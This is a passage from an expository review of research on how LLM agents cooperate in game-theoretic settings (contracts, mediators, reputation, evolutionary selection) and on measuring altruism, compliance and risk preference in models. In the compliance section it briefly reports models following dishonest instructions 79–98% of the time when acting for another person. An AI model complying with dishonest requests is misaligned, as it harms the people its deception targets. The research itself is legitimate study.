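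Researchers have compared four rules that can make cooperation an equilibrium. Under *repetition*, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Under *reputation*, partners change every round, but players see records of each other's past games. Under *mediation*, players can let a third party move for them according to a public plan. Under *contracting*, they can sign an agreement that transfers points between them depending on what each player does.

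### The theorem and its limit

Let *s*\* be a Nash equilibrium of a game with simultaneous moves, and let *a* be a combination of actions with *u*ᵢ(*a*) > *u*ᵢ(*s*\*) for every player *i*. Tewolde and colleagues prove that under each of the four mechanisms, the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs *u*(*a*), even if *a* is not an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, *s*\* is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation.

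All the proofs use a version of grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in *a*, and if anyone deviates, everyone goes back to *s*\*. This threat is credible, unlike the responder's in the ultimatum game, because *s*\* is itself an equilibrium, so nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

The theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms, since a player gains nothing by being the only one to reciprocate, delegate or sign. The new rules therefore turn a dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Exchanging non-binding promises before a single round doesn't achieve even this, because defecting remains dominant.

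### Four mechanisms in the running game

Against a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperation pays if the game is likely enough to continue, as in the repeated game of Pal and colleagues. Let δ be the probability that each round is followed by another. In the running game, cooperating throughout earns at least as much on average as defecting throughout when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues set δ to 0.8, where cooperating earns 10 points on average and defecting earns 7. Their models saw only the last three rounds, but three rounds of punishment are enough to deter defection. A defector gains 1 point at first, then loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 1.95 points on average.

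Reputation works like repetition, except that partners change, so future partners punish a defector. In the strategy that Tewolde and colleagues use for their proof, every player starts out "good" and becomes permanently "bad" by defecting against a good partner. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. A player who defects against a good partner gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so the threshold is again 0.5.

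This strategy requires a lot of information. To tell whether a partner's past defection was justified, a player has to know whether the victim was bad, which depends on the victim's earlier games. The researchers tested one variant that includes these further records and one that shows only the partner's own recent games. For the simpler variant, they prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. A player who punishes a defector under this variant gets a defection on their own record, so the threat to punish may not be credible.

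A mediator can make cooperation an equilibrium in a single round. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| My choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the other player delegates, a player who refuses gets at most 1 point instead of 2. Delegating is never worse than defecting and is sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but only because a player whose partner defects gets 1 point whether they defect or delegate.

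With a contract, cooperation can become strictly dominant. Suppose both players have agreed that a lone defector pays the other 2 points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would be enough. The payment only moves points between the players, unlike the punishments in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which destroyed points. But the contract takes effect only if both players sign, so two players who each expect the other to refuse can still defect.

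### How much of the gain the models recovered

Tewolde and colleagues tested these mechanisms on the six models that had mostly defected in their one-round games, again telling each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% is the average payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the average when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
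|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 89% | 36% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 41% | 17% | 67% | 4% | 32% |
| Reputation, with further records | 36% | 10% | 43% | 2% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 81% | 67% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 78% | 71% | 80% |

Every mechanism raised the average, but the ranking depends on the game. Repetition, mediation and contracts score close together in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition ranks first in the trust game. Contracts lead overall because they also work with three players or four possible prices. Each match-up was run only three times, so small differences mean little, but the gap between contracts and reputation is large in three of the four games.

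The models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest. When a second model classified the reasons in their written reasoning, the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium. This fits the theorem, which assumes no concern for others.

High averages can hide unequal results, because contracts move points between players. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that occasionally defected.

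### Proposing and voting

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, then everyone voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Players then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about a fifth lower in the other two games, partly because GPT-4o proposed poor designs. An easy mistake is to design a mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates, since the other player can then defect and earn 3 points.

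Contract proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, perhaps because its two players have different roles but the contract sets the same payment for an action whichever player takes it. Claude's contracts worked 83% of the time in that game, while the other models' contracts worked 50% to 67% of the time.

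A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. In most settings, at least one proposal had everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator that had won the vote, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

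All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but they differ in how much a player must believe about the others. Under a good contract, cooperating is best whatever anyone else does. A mediator can come close to this in the prisoner's dilemma, but no mediator can make delegating weakly dominant in the trust game or the traveller's dilemma. When the game is repeated, cooperating benefits a player only if the partner reciprocates. With reputation, it helps only if future partners, whom the player may never have met, read the record the same way.

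In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a mechanism's effect depends on how easily an agent can see what it changes and use that to make a decision. The reputation results fit this explanation. Under reputation, models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning, far more than under the other mechanisms. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet, so a good record brought little reward. Models cooperated less often when they were given further records, although the theory requires those records.

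In theory, a higher chance of future rounds also makes cooperation easier to sustain. But in the simpler reputation variant, raising that chance from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.54 to 1.32 points. The models evidently did not weigh future rewards as the theory assumes.

Repetition has a different weakness. In a three-player public goods game, a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of both this game and the traveller's dilemma, which left their partners little cooperation to reciprocate.

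The ranking may also reflect how the researchers built each mechanism. Proposing and voting let the models agree on a plan before they played, while the reputation games gave them no way to agree on what a record means. Tewolde therefore treats the results as a comparison of these particular versions and expects that other versions could rank differently.

Plain-language gossip is one alternative to raw records. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, self-interested agents comment publicly on one another's behaviour in a game where the recipient of help can never repay the donor directly. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that such gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read each other's messages before acting. An agent that reads a judgement such as "this player refused to help someone who deserved it" does not have to work out who was at fault.

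### When users switch to the highest earners

To simulate users switching to better-scoring models, Tewolde and colleagues used *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of selection. All six models start with equal shares of the population. Each step multiplies a model's share by *e* raised to the power of 0.1 times its current average payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to one. They ran 1,000 steps. The payoffs change as the shares change, because each model meets a different mix of partners.

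The running prisoner's dilemma shows why the rules matter. In a single round, a defector always earns 1 point more than a cooperator facing the same mix of partners. Cooperators therefore die out, and in a population that starts evenly split, the average payoff drops from 1.5 to 1.

Now let the game continue with probability 0.8 and replace the cooperators with players of grim trigger. These are the average totals per match:

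| | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 10 | 4 |
| **Constant defection** | 7 | 5 |

In an evenly mixed population, grim trigger earns 7 points and constant defection earns 6, so grim trigger spreads. Its advantage grows as it spreads, because its players meet each other more often. But if these conditional cooperators start as less than a quarter of the population, constant defection earns more and takes over.

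The six models met that requirement. Under selection, the share of the possible gain they recovered rose from 59% to 99% with repetition, from 70% to 100% with mediation, and from 80% to nearly 100% with contracts. With no mechanism, the share fell from 7% to 2%. Some models that did well at first did worse later. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B started second-best and finished second-worst, probably because it had profited from weaker models that selection removed.

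These simulations can only change the mix of the six models, so they can't produce a new model that is better at exploiting the rest, which a developer might build if it were profitable. The researchers also couldn't run them for reputation, the mechanism that needed help most, because payoffs under reputation don't come from fixed match-ups. And selection doesn't always favour cooperation when players meet repeatedly. In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, it sometimes favoured a model whose groups usually missed the target.

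### Evolution among strategies that models write

In another kind of selection experiment, models write complete strategies in advance. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model from the same company then turned each strategy into code. The study did this with three kinds of prompt: one in the language of game theory, one that disguised the game as a real-world situation, and one that asked the model to criticise and improve its first attempt.

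The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds, and the results fed into a *Moran process*, a model of evolution in a small population. At each step, one of 12 agents is copied, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. This continues until all 12 agents have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, with 500 runs of each.

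| Aggressive agents at the start | Moves flipped by accident | Aggressive takeovers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

Without accidental moves, aggression always did worse than chance, even when aggressive agents started as the majority. The cooperative strategies had a large advantage because they cooperated conditionally. With the game-theory prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another but only 3% of the time with aggressive ones. They earned 3 points a round among themselves, while the aggressive strategies earned barely more than 1 against any opponent.

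Accidents weaken this defence, since a cooperative player may retaliate against a move its partner didn't intend. With accidents, aggressive takeovers became more common in every combination of model and prompt. When accidents were combined with an aggressive majority, takeovers exceeded the level expected by chance in three of the 12 combinations according to the paper's table, but in two according to its text.

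Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the models have a "cooperative bias" because the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of 12 combinations when the population was balanced and there were no accidents. But its margin over the neutral attitude was often tiny, and many neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones. Because the prompt told the models which attitude to write for, the experiment shows which of their strategies survive, but not which kind they would choose to write.

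The count is also fragile. In *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a follow-up with four Chinese models, cooperation came first in 6 of 12 combinations, but this rose to 9 after a different model rewrote the code for a tenth of the strategies. Aggression never came first in either version, so its weakness is the more reliable result.

Better-written strategies can make aggression more successful. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised its strategies, the aggressive ones' earnings rose from 61% to 91% of what the cooperative ones earned, and their takeovers in the balanced, accident-free population rose from 2% to 23%. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a simulation with hundreds of agents by Willis and colleagues, in which newer models made group outcomes worse. That simulation used a different form of selection, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

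### Cooperating with similar agents

Another possible mechanism is to tell agents how alike they are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning using *b*, the probability that the other player will make the same change of strategy as oneself. In the running game, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection gets 1 point with probability *b* and 3 points otherwise, for an expected 3 − 2*b*. This is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation when *b* is above one half. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2*b*, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection, again when *b* is above one half. Mutual defection is therefore unstable above that threshold, whereas it remains stable under the other mechanisms.

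This conclusion depends on treating a player's choice as evidence about the other player's, which many decision theorists reject. The players can't cause each other to cooperate, so defection is still the dominant action in the usual sense.

Many models act on the reasoning anyway. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

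The models recovered about 72% of the possible gain when given real similarity scores calculated from their answers to tests of moral reasoning or personality, but less than 2% when the scores came from a difficult knowledge test. The 72% is slightly more than mediation achieved, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Most models hardly considered where a score came from, although it should matter. Of the five models tested on this, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored scores that the prompt said came from dice rolls or coin tosses. Anyone who could fake a similarity score could therefore exploit the others.

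### Who enforces the agreement

The strong results for contracts assume that payments happen automatically and that players can pay each other in points they value equally. Real agents may break their promises, and some losses are hard to make up for with money. Mediation similarly assumes a third party that always follows its published plan.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) test agreements with and without enforcement. Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, and each may need chips that the other holds. In one version, they can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves and then break the promise. In others, they negotiate a contract before they start. Either the harness carries out a structured list of terms, or a separate model rereads the whole negotiation before each move and decides what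 the players agreed. Wyse and colleagues find that these contracts, which the agents write and an outside system enforces, can improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves.

Enforcement also may not help if the parties can renegotiate the terms. In a *hold-up problem*, one party invests in something that is valuable only within the relationship, and the other then demands a better deal. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that renegotiable contract terms don't solve this problem, and that agents played closer to the equilibrium than people do. It also cites an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models chose enforceable contracts where people often relied on trust, and reasoning models chose such contracts even more. Such agents have good reason to want binding contracts, since they may be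 less willing than people to keep a bargain that nobody enforces.

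## Altruism, compliance and risk preference as traits of models

Whether an agent needs a binding contract depends partly on how it behaves without one. Researchers often describe that behaviour with words for human character, such as altruistic, obedient or cautious. A *trait* is a stable tendency that explains a model's choices in several situations. To attribute a trait to a model, a researcher has to find the same tendency in different games and rule out other explanations for the choices.

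A model that gives half its money to a stranger may value the stranger's gain, but it may also have learned that half is the usual answer, inferred that the experimenter hopes for a fair split, or attached no value to the money. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by looking at the model's choices in other games, especially games where helping doesn't mean splitting something equally.

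### Giving with nothing to gain

Altruism means giving something up to benefit someone else. The *dictator game* isolates it better than most games do. One player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $100 and decides how much to give a stranger. The stranger has no say and cannot reward or punish the dictator, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. In earlier experiments, people gave about 28% on average, according to a review cited in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

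An offer in the ultimatum game is harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears a refusal also offers a good share. The responder's choice is no better as a measure of altruism, because refusing costs both players money, so a selfish responder and a generous one would both accept even a low offer. At most, the choice shows how much the responder dislikes an unequal split. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses it to measure altruism in Llama 3.3 70B, which accepts or refuses a share of 100 tokens.

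Economists often describe that dislike with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ and the other player receives *x*ⱼ, the first player's utility is

*x*ᵢ − α(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) when *i* has less than the other, and

*x*ᵢ − β(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) when *i* has at least as much.

The number α measures how much a player minds having less than the other player, and β how much they mind having more. For a dictator with $10 and a β of 0.25, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 7.5 and an even split is worth 5, so the dictator keeps everything. With a β of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4, so the dictator splits evenly. The choice changes at a β of 0.5, because each dollar given away costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by $2. The formula predicts gifts of half or nothing, so an average gift of 28% must come from differences between people or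 from motives the formula leaves out.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated α (aversion to being behind) and β (aversion to being ahead) for Gemma-7B, a small open model. Its α was 0.454 and its β was 0.542, while typical human values are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. On these estimates, Gemma's choices show more aversion to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the human pattern.

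The estimates are shaky, though. The researchers calculated β from ultimatum offers, but a proposer may also offer more to avoid refusal. Their α conflicts with their report that Gemma accepted any positive offer. With an α of 0.454, an offer of $1 out of $10 would be worth 1 − 0.454 × 8 ≈ −2.6, so Gemma should have refused it.

### Four models and human players

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models with people in the same set of games. The study collected 100 valid answers per model for each decision. In the table, a dash means the paper reports no such difference from people.

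| Decision | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift in the dictator game | Larger | Larger | Larger | – |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | – | – | Larger | – |
| Lowest offer accepted | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| Contribution to a public good | – | Larger | Smaller | – |
| Risk taken in the bomb task | Less | More | More | Less |

Three of the four models gave more than people in the dictator game, but only DeepSeek also gave more than people in the public goods game. Qwen gave more than people in one game and less in the other. Both games involve paying to benefit others, so a single trait of altruism would have pushed both choices in the same direction.

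GPT-4o provides better evidence than Gemma for the reversed pattern. It gave exactly $50 of $100 in the dictator game, and as a responder it always accepted offers as low as $1. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the gift implies a β of at least 0.5. Accepting $1 while the proposer keeps $99 implies an α of at most 1/98, or about 0.01. But two simple habits, sharing equally and never turning down money, would produce the same answers.

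### What drives giving inside a model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the internal source of giving in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They gave the model two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word. Told that it was "generous", it gave 49.1% on average, and told that it was "selfish", it gave 22.1%. With neither word, it gave 46.4%.
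2. They picked out 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, whose activity consistently differed between the two prompts and between eight reworded pairs.
3. They left the prompt unchanged and replaced the activity of chosen features with their activity under the opposite prompt.
4. They combined the differences into a single adjustment, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity under a prompt with no persona.

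The third step shows that some of these features affect giving. When the researchers replaced the activity of 328 features that were relatively more active in reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic problems, giving under the generous prompt fell by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a similar number of features linked to quicker judgements lowered it by 1 point, and replacing random features from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6.

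The adjustment from the fourth step also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. It invested 43.2% when the researchers pushed it toward generosity and 2.8% when they pushed it away from it. Its answers to three trick arithmetic questions hardly changed, so the adjustment didn't simply make it write larger numbers.

This is stronger evidence for a shared cause than similar behaviour in several games, but the cause may not be altruism. Pushing the model in the generous direction also raised the lowest ultimatum offer it would accept. An altruistic responder would accept lower offers, because refusing takes money from the proposer. A preference for equal splits explains both the greater generosity and the higher minimum, and some of the features promote words such as "split" and "equal".

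The unadjusted model is also inconsistent, giving 46.4% to a stranger who could return nothing but investing only 16.4% with a partner who could return something. A shared mechanism can influence both choices without making them equally generous.

### Sacrifice for a group

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, looked for altruism in a simulated town. Their 225 agents could move among nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50. An agent's satisfaction peaked at 1 when its neighbourhood was half full, and fell more slowly as the neighbourhood filled beyond that point than as it emptied. The group did best with 25 agents in each neighbourhood.

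If an agent moves from a neighbourhood of 20 to one that already has 29, its own satisfaction rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The 19 agents it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and the 29 it joins lose 0.02 each, so the town's total satisfaction falls by 1.24. An agent that stays put gives up a small gain to spare the others a larger loss.

The researchers call Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two DeepSeek models they tested "Altruistic Optimizers" because these models consistently put the group first. They call o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B "Adaptive Egoists". These models mostly acted in their own interest, but made more sacrifices when the agents could post messages on a shared board.

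The label for o1-mini fits its free-riding in the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The label for DeepSeek-R1 conflicts with Li and Shirado's results, in which the model never cooperated in a one-round prisoner's dilemma or public goods game. The prompts may explain the conflict, because Li and Shirado named no goal, whereas the agents in the simulated town were told to consider both their own satisfaction and the total. A model that puts the group first after such a prompt may be altruistic or just following instructions.

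### Compliance

*Compliance* means following the instructions in a prompt, persona or rule. It concerns the author of those instructions, while cooperation concerns the other player. Both produce the same behavior when the model is instructed to cooperate, so a researcher can separate them by keeping the game the same and instructing the model to be selfish instead.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) did this with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. In its trust game, both players start with 12 points. The sender gives up 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the receiver gets triple that amount and returns as much as they like. The models played with no persona, with a selfish persona and with an unselfish one. The table shows the share of available points that players sent or returned in single-round games.

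| | No persona | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, sent | About 50% | 23% | 73% |
| Claude, sent | About 50% | 20% | 87% |
| Bard, sent | About 50% | 49% | 66% |
| All three models, returned | 23–32% | 0–17% | 37–50% |
| People, returned | 17% | 18% | 20% |

The last row compares the personas with differences between people. The researchers sorted 82 participants, all women, by how much they had given in a dictator game. The least and most generous groups returned almost the same share in the trust game. In the models, one word in the prompt changed returns greatly, and changing the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as much effect as changing the model.

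The amount a player returns in a single round is a better test of selfishness than the amount it sends, because even a selfish sender may trust the partner. With a selfish persona, Claude returned nothing, while Bard returned about as much as a person. Claude was less consistent as a selfish sender, sending 66% in the first of six fixed rounds but only 18% when the game could end early.

These chatbots date from the winter of 2023–24. One weakness of the procedure is that the model played both sides of 30 one-round games in a single request, so its choices as sender and receiver were not independent.

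Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (October 2026) found strong compliance in newer models too. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, they gave three open models written profiles that described what to value. They then used the models' play in three social dilemmas to estimate how much weight each model put on its partner's payoff compared with its own. The weight averaged 5% when the profile called for no concern for the partner and 93% when it called for concern only for the partner.

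Compliance also depended on the game. Under the same instruction to care only about the environment, models gave it an estimated 99% of the weight in a collective-risk game, 88% in a public goods game and 42% in a game about sharing a common resource.

Models also comply with instructions to be dishonest. Affonso cites a 2025 experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which models acting for someone else followed dishonest requests 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people in the same role. For anyone dealing with another person's agent, this compliance matters more than the model's default generosity, because that person writes the prompt.

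Compliance might also explain some of the giving in dictator games where the model has no persona. A model trained to be helpful may treat the question as a request for a fair answer. The neutral prompts in these studies provide no way to distinguish this from concern for the recipient.

### One hundred boxes and a bomb

The bomb task measures risk preference without involving another player. One of 100 boxes contains a bomb. A player chooses how many boxes to open and earns a point for each, or nothing if the bomb is among them. A player who opens *k* boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − *k*)/100, so the expected payoff is *k*(100 − *k*)/100. This peaks at 25 points when *k* is 50. A *risk-neutral* player, who cares only about the average payoff, therefore opens 50 boxes.

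A *risk-averse* player opens fewer boxes. If a player's utility is the square root of the money won, each extra point adds less than the one before, and the player maximises √*k* × (100 − *k*). The derivative is (100 − *k*)/(2√*k*) − √*k*, which is zero when 100 − *k* = 2*k*, so the best number is about 33. Opening 33 boxes earns 22.1 points on average, so this player gives up about 3 points for a better chance of winning something.

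In the study by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 mostly opened exactly 50 boxes. People opened fewer on average, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 opened fewer still. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 therefore appear risk neutral, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 appear risk averse.

But 50 is also half of 100, and DeepSeek always contributed half of its points to the public good, so it may favour the middle of the range. A version with two bombs could separate the explanations, because a risk-neutral player would then open about 33 boxes, while a model that tends to choose half would still open 50.

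### Lotteries and portfolios

The test that Fan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B cannot distinguish between some levels of risk aversion. It offered a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning *n* tokens, with *n* between 10 and 180. A risk-neutral player gambles when *n* is above 100. A player whose utility is the square root of the tokens won needs *n* to be at least 200, since half of √200 equals √50. That player would refuse every gamble on offer, as would someone far more cautious.

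Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments. In one example, the first option has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (how widely returns vary) of 10%, and the second has 12% and 20%. The models answered with a single letter. For open models, the researchers read the internal score behind each possible letter to measure how strongly the model preferred each option. For closed models, they estimated this from repeated answers.

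All twelve models were risk averse, though the degree varied by developer. They ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were clearly worse. But moving an option to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a third option that nobody should choose could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The ranking was fairly stable, but these irrelevant details can decide the choice when two options are close.

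Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its later choices closely matched that level, so a developer or user can set this preference.

Corazzini and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on gambles. The model was close to risk neutral when it could only win. When it could also lose, the possible gain had to be about 1.5 times the possible loss for it to accept, compared with about 2.25 times for people.

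The researchers then gave the model a male or female name and found no difference between the two. Either name, however, lowered the loss-aversion estimate from 1.54 to 0.80. Taken literally, this means the model went from weighting losses more heavily than gains to weighting them less heavily. But the fit was poor, and the estimates for both names were identical round numbers, which may mean that the calculation hit a preset limit.

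### Swerving is not caution

Affonso measures risk-taking partly with the game of *chicken*. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or dares the other to. Here is one set of payoffs for the game:

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Dare** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver swerves with probability *q*, daring earns 4*q* on average and swerving earns 1 + 2*q*. A risk-neutral driver therefore dares when *q* is above one half and swerves when it is below. Two drivers with the same attitude to risk can choose differently because their estimates of *q* differ.

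The choice may also involve no risk. Against a script that always dares, swerving earns 1 for certain and daring earns 0, so even a risk-seeking player should swerve once the pattern is clear. Against a script that always swerves, daring earns a certain 4 and swerving a certain 3. A model that keeps swerving gives up 1 point to leave the other driver 2 points better off, the same trade as cooperating in the running prisoner's dilemma example. Altruism, habit or a mistake could explain that choice, but fear of a crash can't.

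Affonso reports that 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, and concludes that models converge on low risk. The index combines two versions of chicken with two games about sending and interpreting messages. A low score could reflect caution, but it could also reflect an expectation that the other driver won't swerve, or a preference for cooperating. We can't infer from it how many boxes the same model would open.

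*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) has a similar problem. It measures "risk appetite" by how often a model dares in chicken, how often it hunts the stag in a stag hunt, and how high it bids in a second-price auction. Daring is the uncooperative choice and hunting the stag is the cooperative one, so a model that always cooperates looks cautious in the first game and bold in the second. In the auction, the best bid doesn't depend on the bidder's attitude to risk. Two dimensions capture 69% of the differences between the ten models in the paper, which interprets them as competitiveness and trust in the opponent, neither of which is risk preference.

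### Steady styles at the poker table

The best evidence for a stable style of risk-taking comes from Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had six models play Texas Hold'em at tables of six, first against copies of themselves and then against one another. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands in both settings. They recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised before the first shared cards appeared.

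Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model.

The models mostly kept their styles when their opponents changed. Four of them showed no significant change at mixed tables, while GPT-5.4 became more active and Gemini more cautious, which widened the gap between the boldest and the most cautious model.

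Entering a hand also depends on how well a player judges the cards and the opponents, so it isn't a pure measure of risk preference. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands and Gemini 8%. GPT-5.4 may have played more hands partly because it expected to win them. It also lost less than Gemini 3.1 Pro against the near-equilibrium program of Provost and colleagues, so skill plausibly explains part of the difference. Rong and colleagues report how many hands each model won and the average size of its wins, but neither figure shows which model made the most money.

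The models also responded differently to higher stakes. The researchers raised the larger forced bet from 10 to 50, 100 and 200 chips, while every player still started with 1,000. Claude cut back most, entering fewer hands and raising less often. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini hardly changed. These differences may again reflect judgement as well as risk preference, since good play also changes when the forced bets take a larger share of a player's chips.

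### Preferences in tests and preferences in play

Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences measured in simple tasks predict how Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B behave in games. Each model took 15 tests like those economists use to learn what people value, such as choosing how to divide money or whether to pay for environmental protection. The models then played a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-resource game for one to five rounds. Their partner was scripted, and the prompt included the rule it followed.

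To compare the two settings, the researchers described both with the same utility function. A model's utility depends on its own money *X*, its partner's money *Y*, the gap between them, and an environmental outcome *E*:

θₘ[(1 − θₐ)*X* + θₐ*Y*] − θₑ|*X* − *Y*| + θᵥ*E*.

The four weights stand for concern with money, altruism, dislike of inequality and concern for the environment. The altruism weight, θₐ, ranges from 0, where only the model's own money counts, to 1, where only its partner's money counts.

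A model can also choose badly given its preferences, so a short-sighted model could be mistaken for a selfish one. The researchers therefore estimated five more numbers at the same time: how much the model discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, how reliably it picks the better action, how strongly it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random.

With no persona, all three models had an altruism weight of about one half in the tests and close to zero in every game. A difference this large can change how much a player contributes. Suppose a contributor gets back 0.6 of each token and the partner gets 0.8, so the contributor loses 0.4. If we leave the environment aside, a player who values both payoffs equally contributes everything, and a player with no altruism contributes nothing. The models also put much less weight on the environment in the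 games than in the tests.

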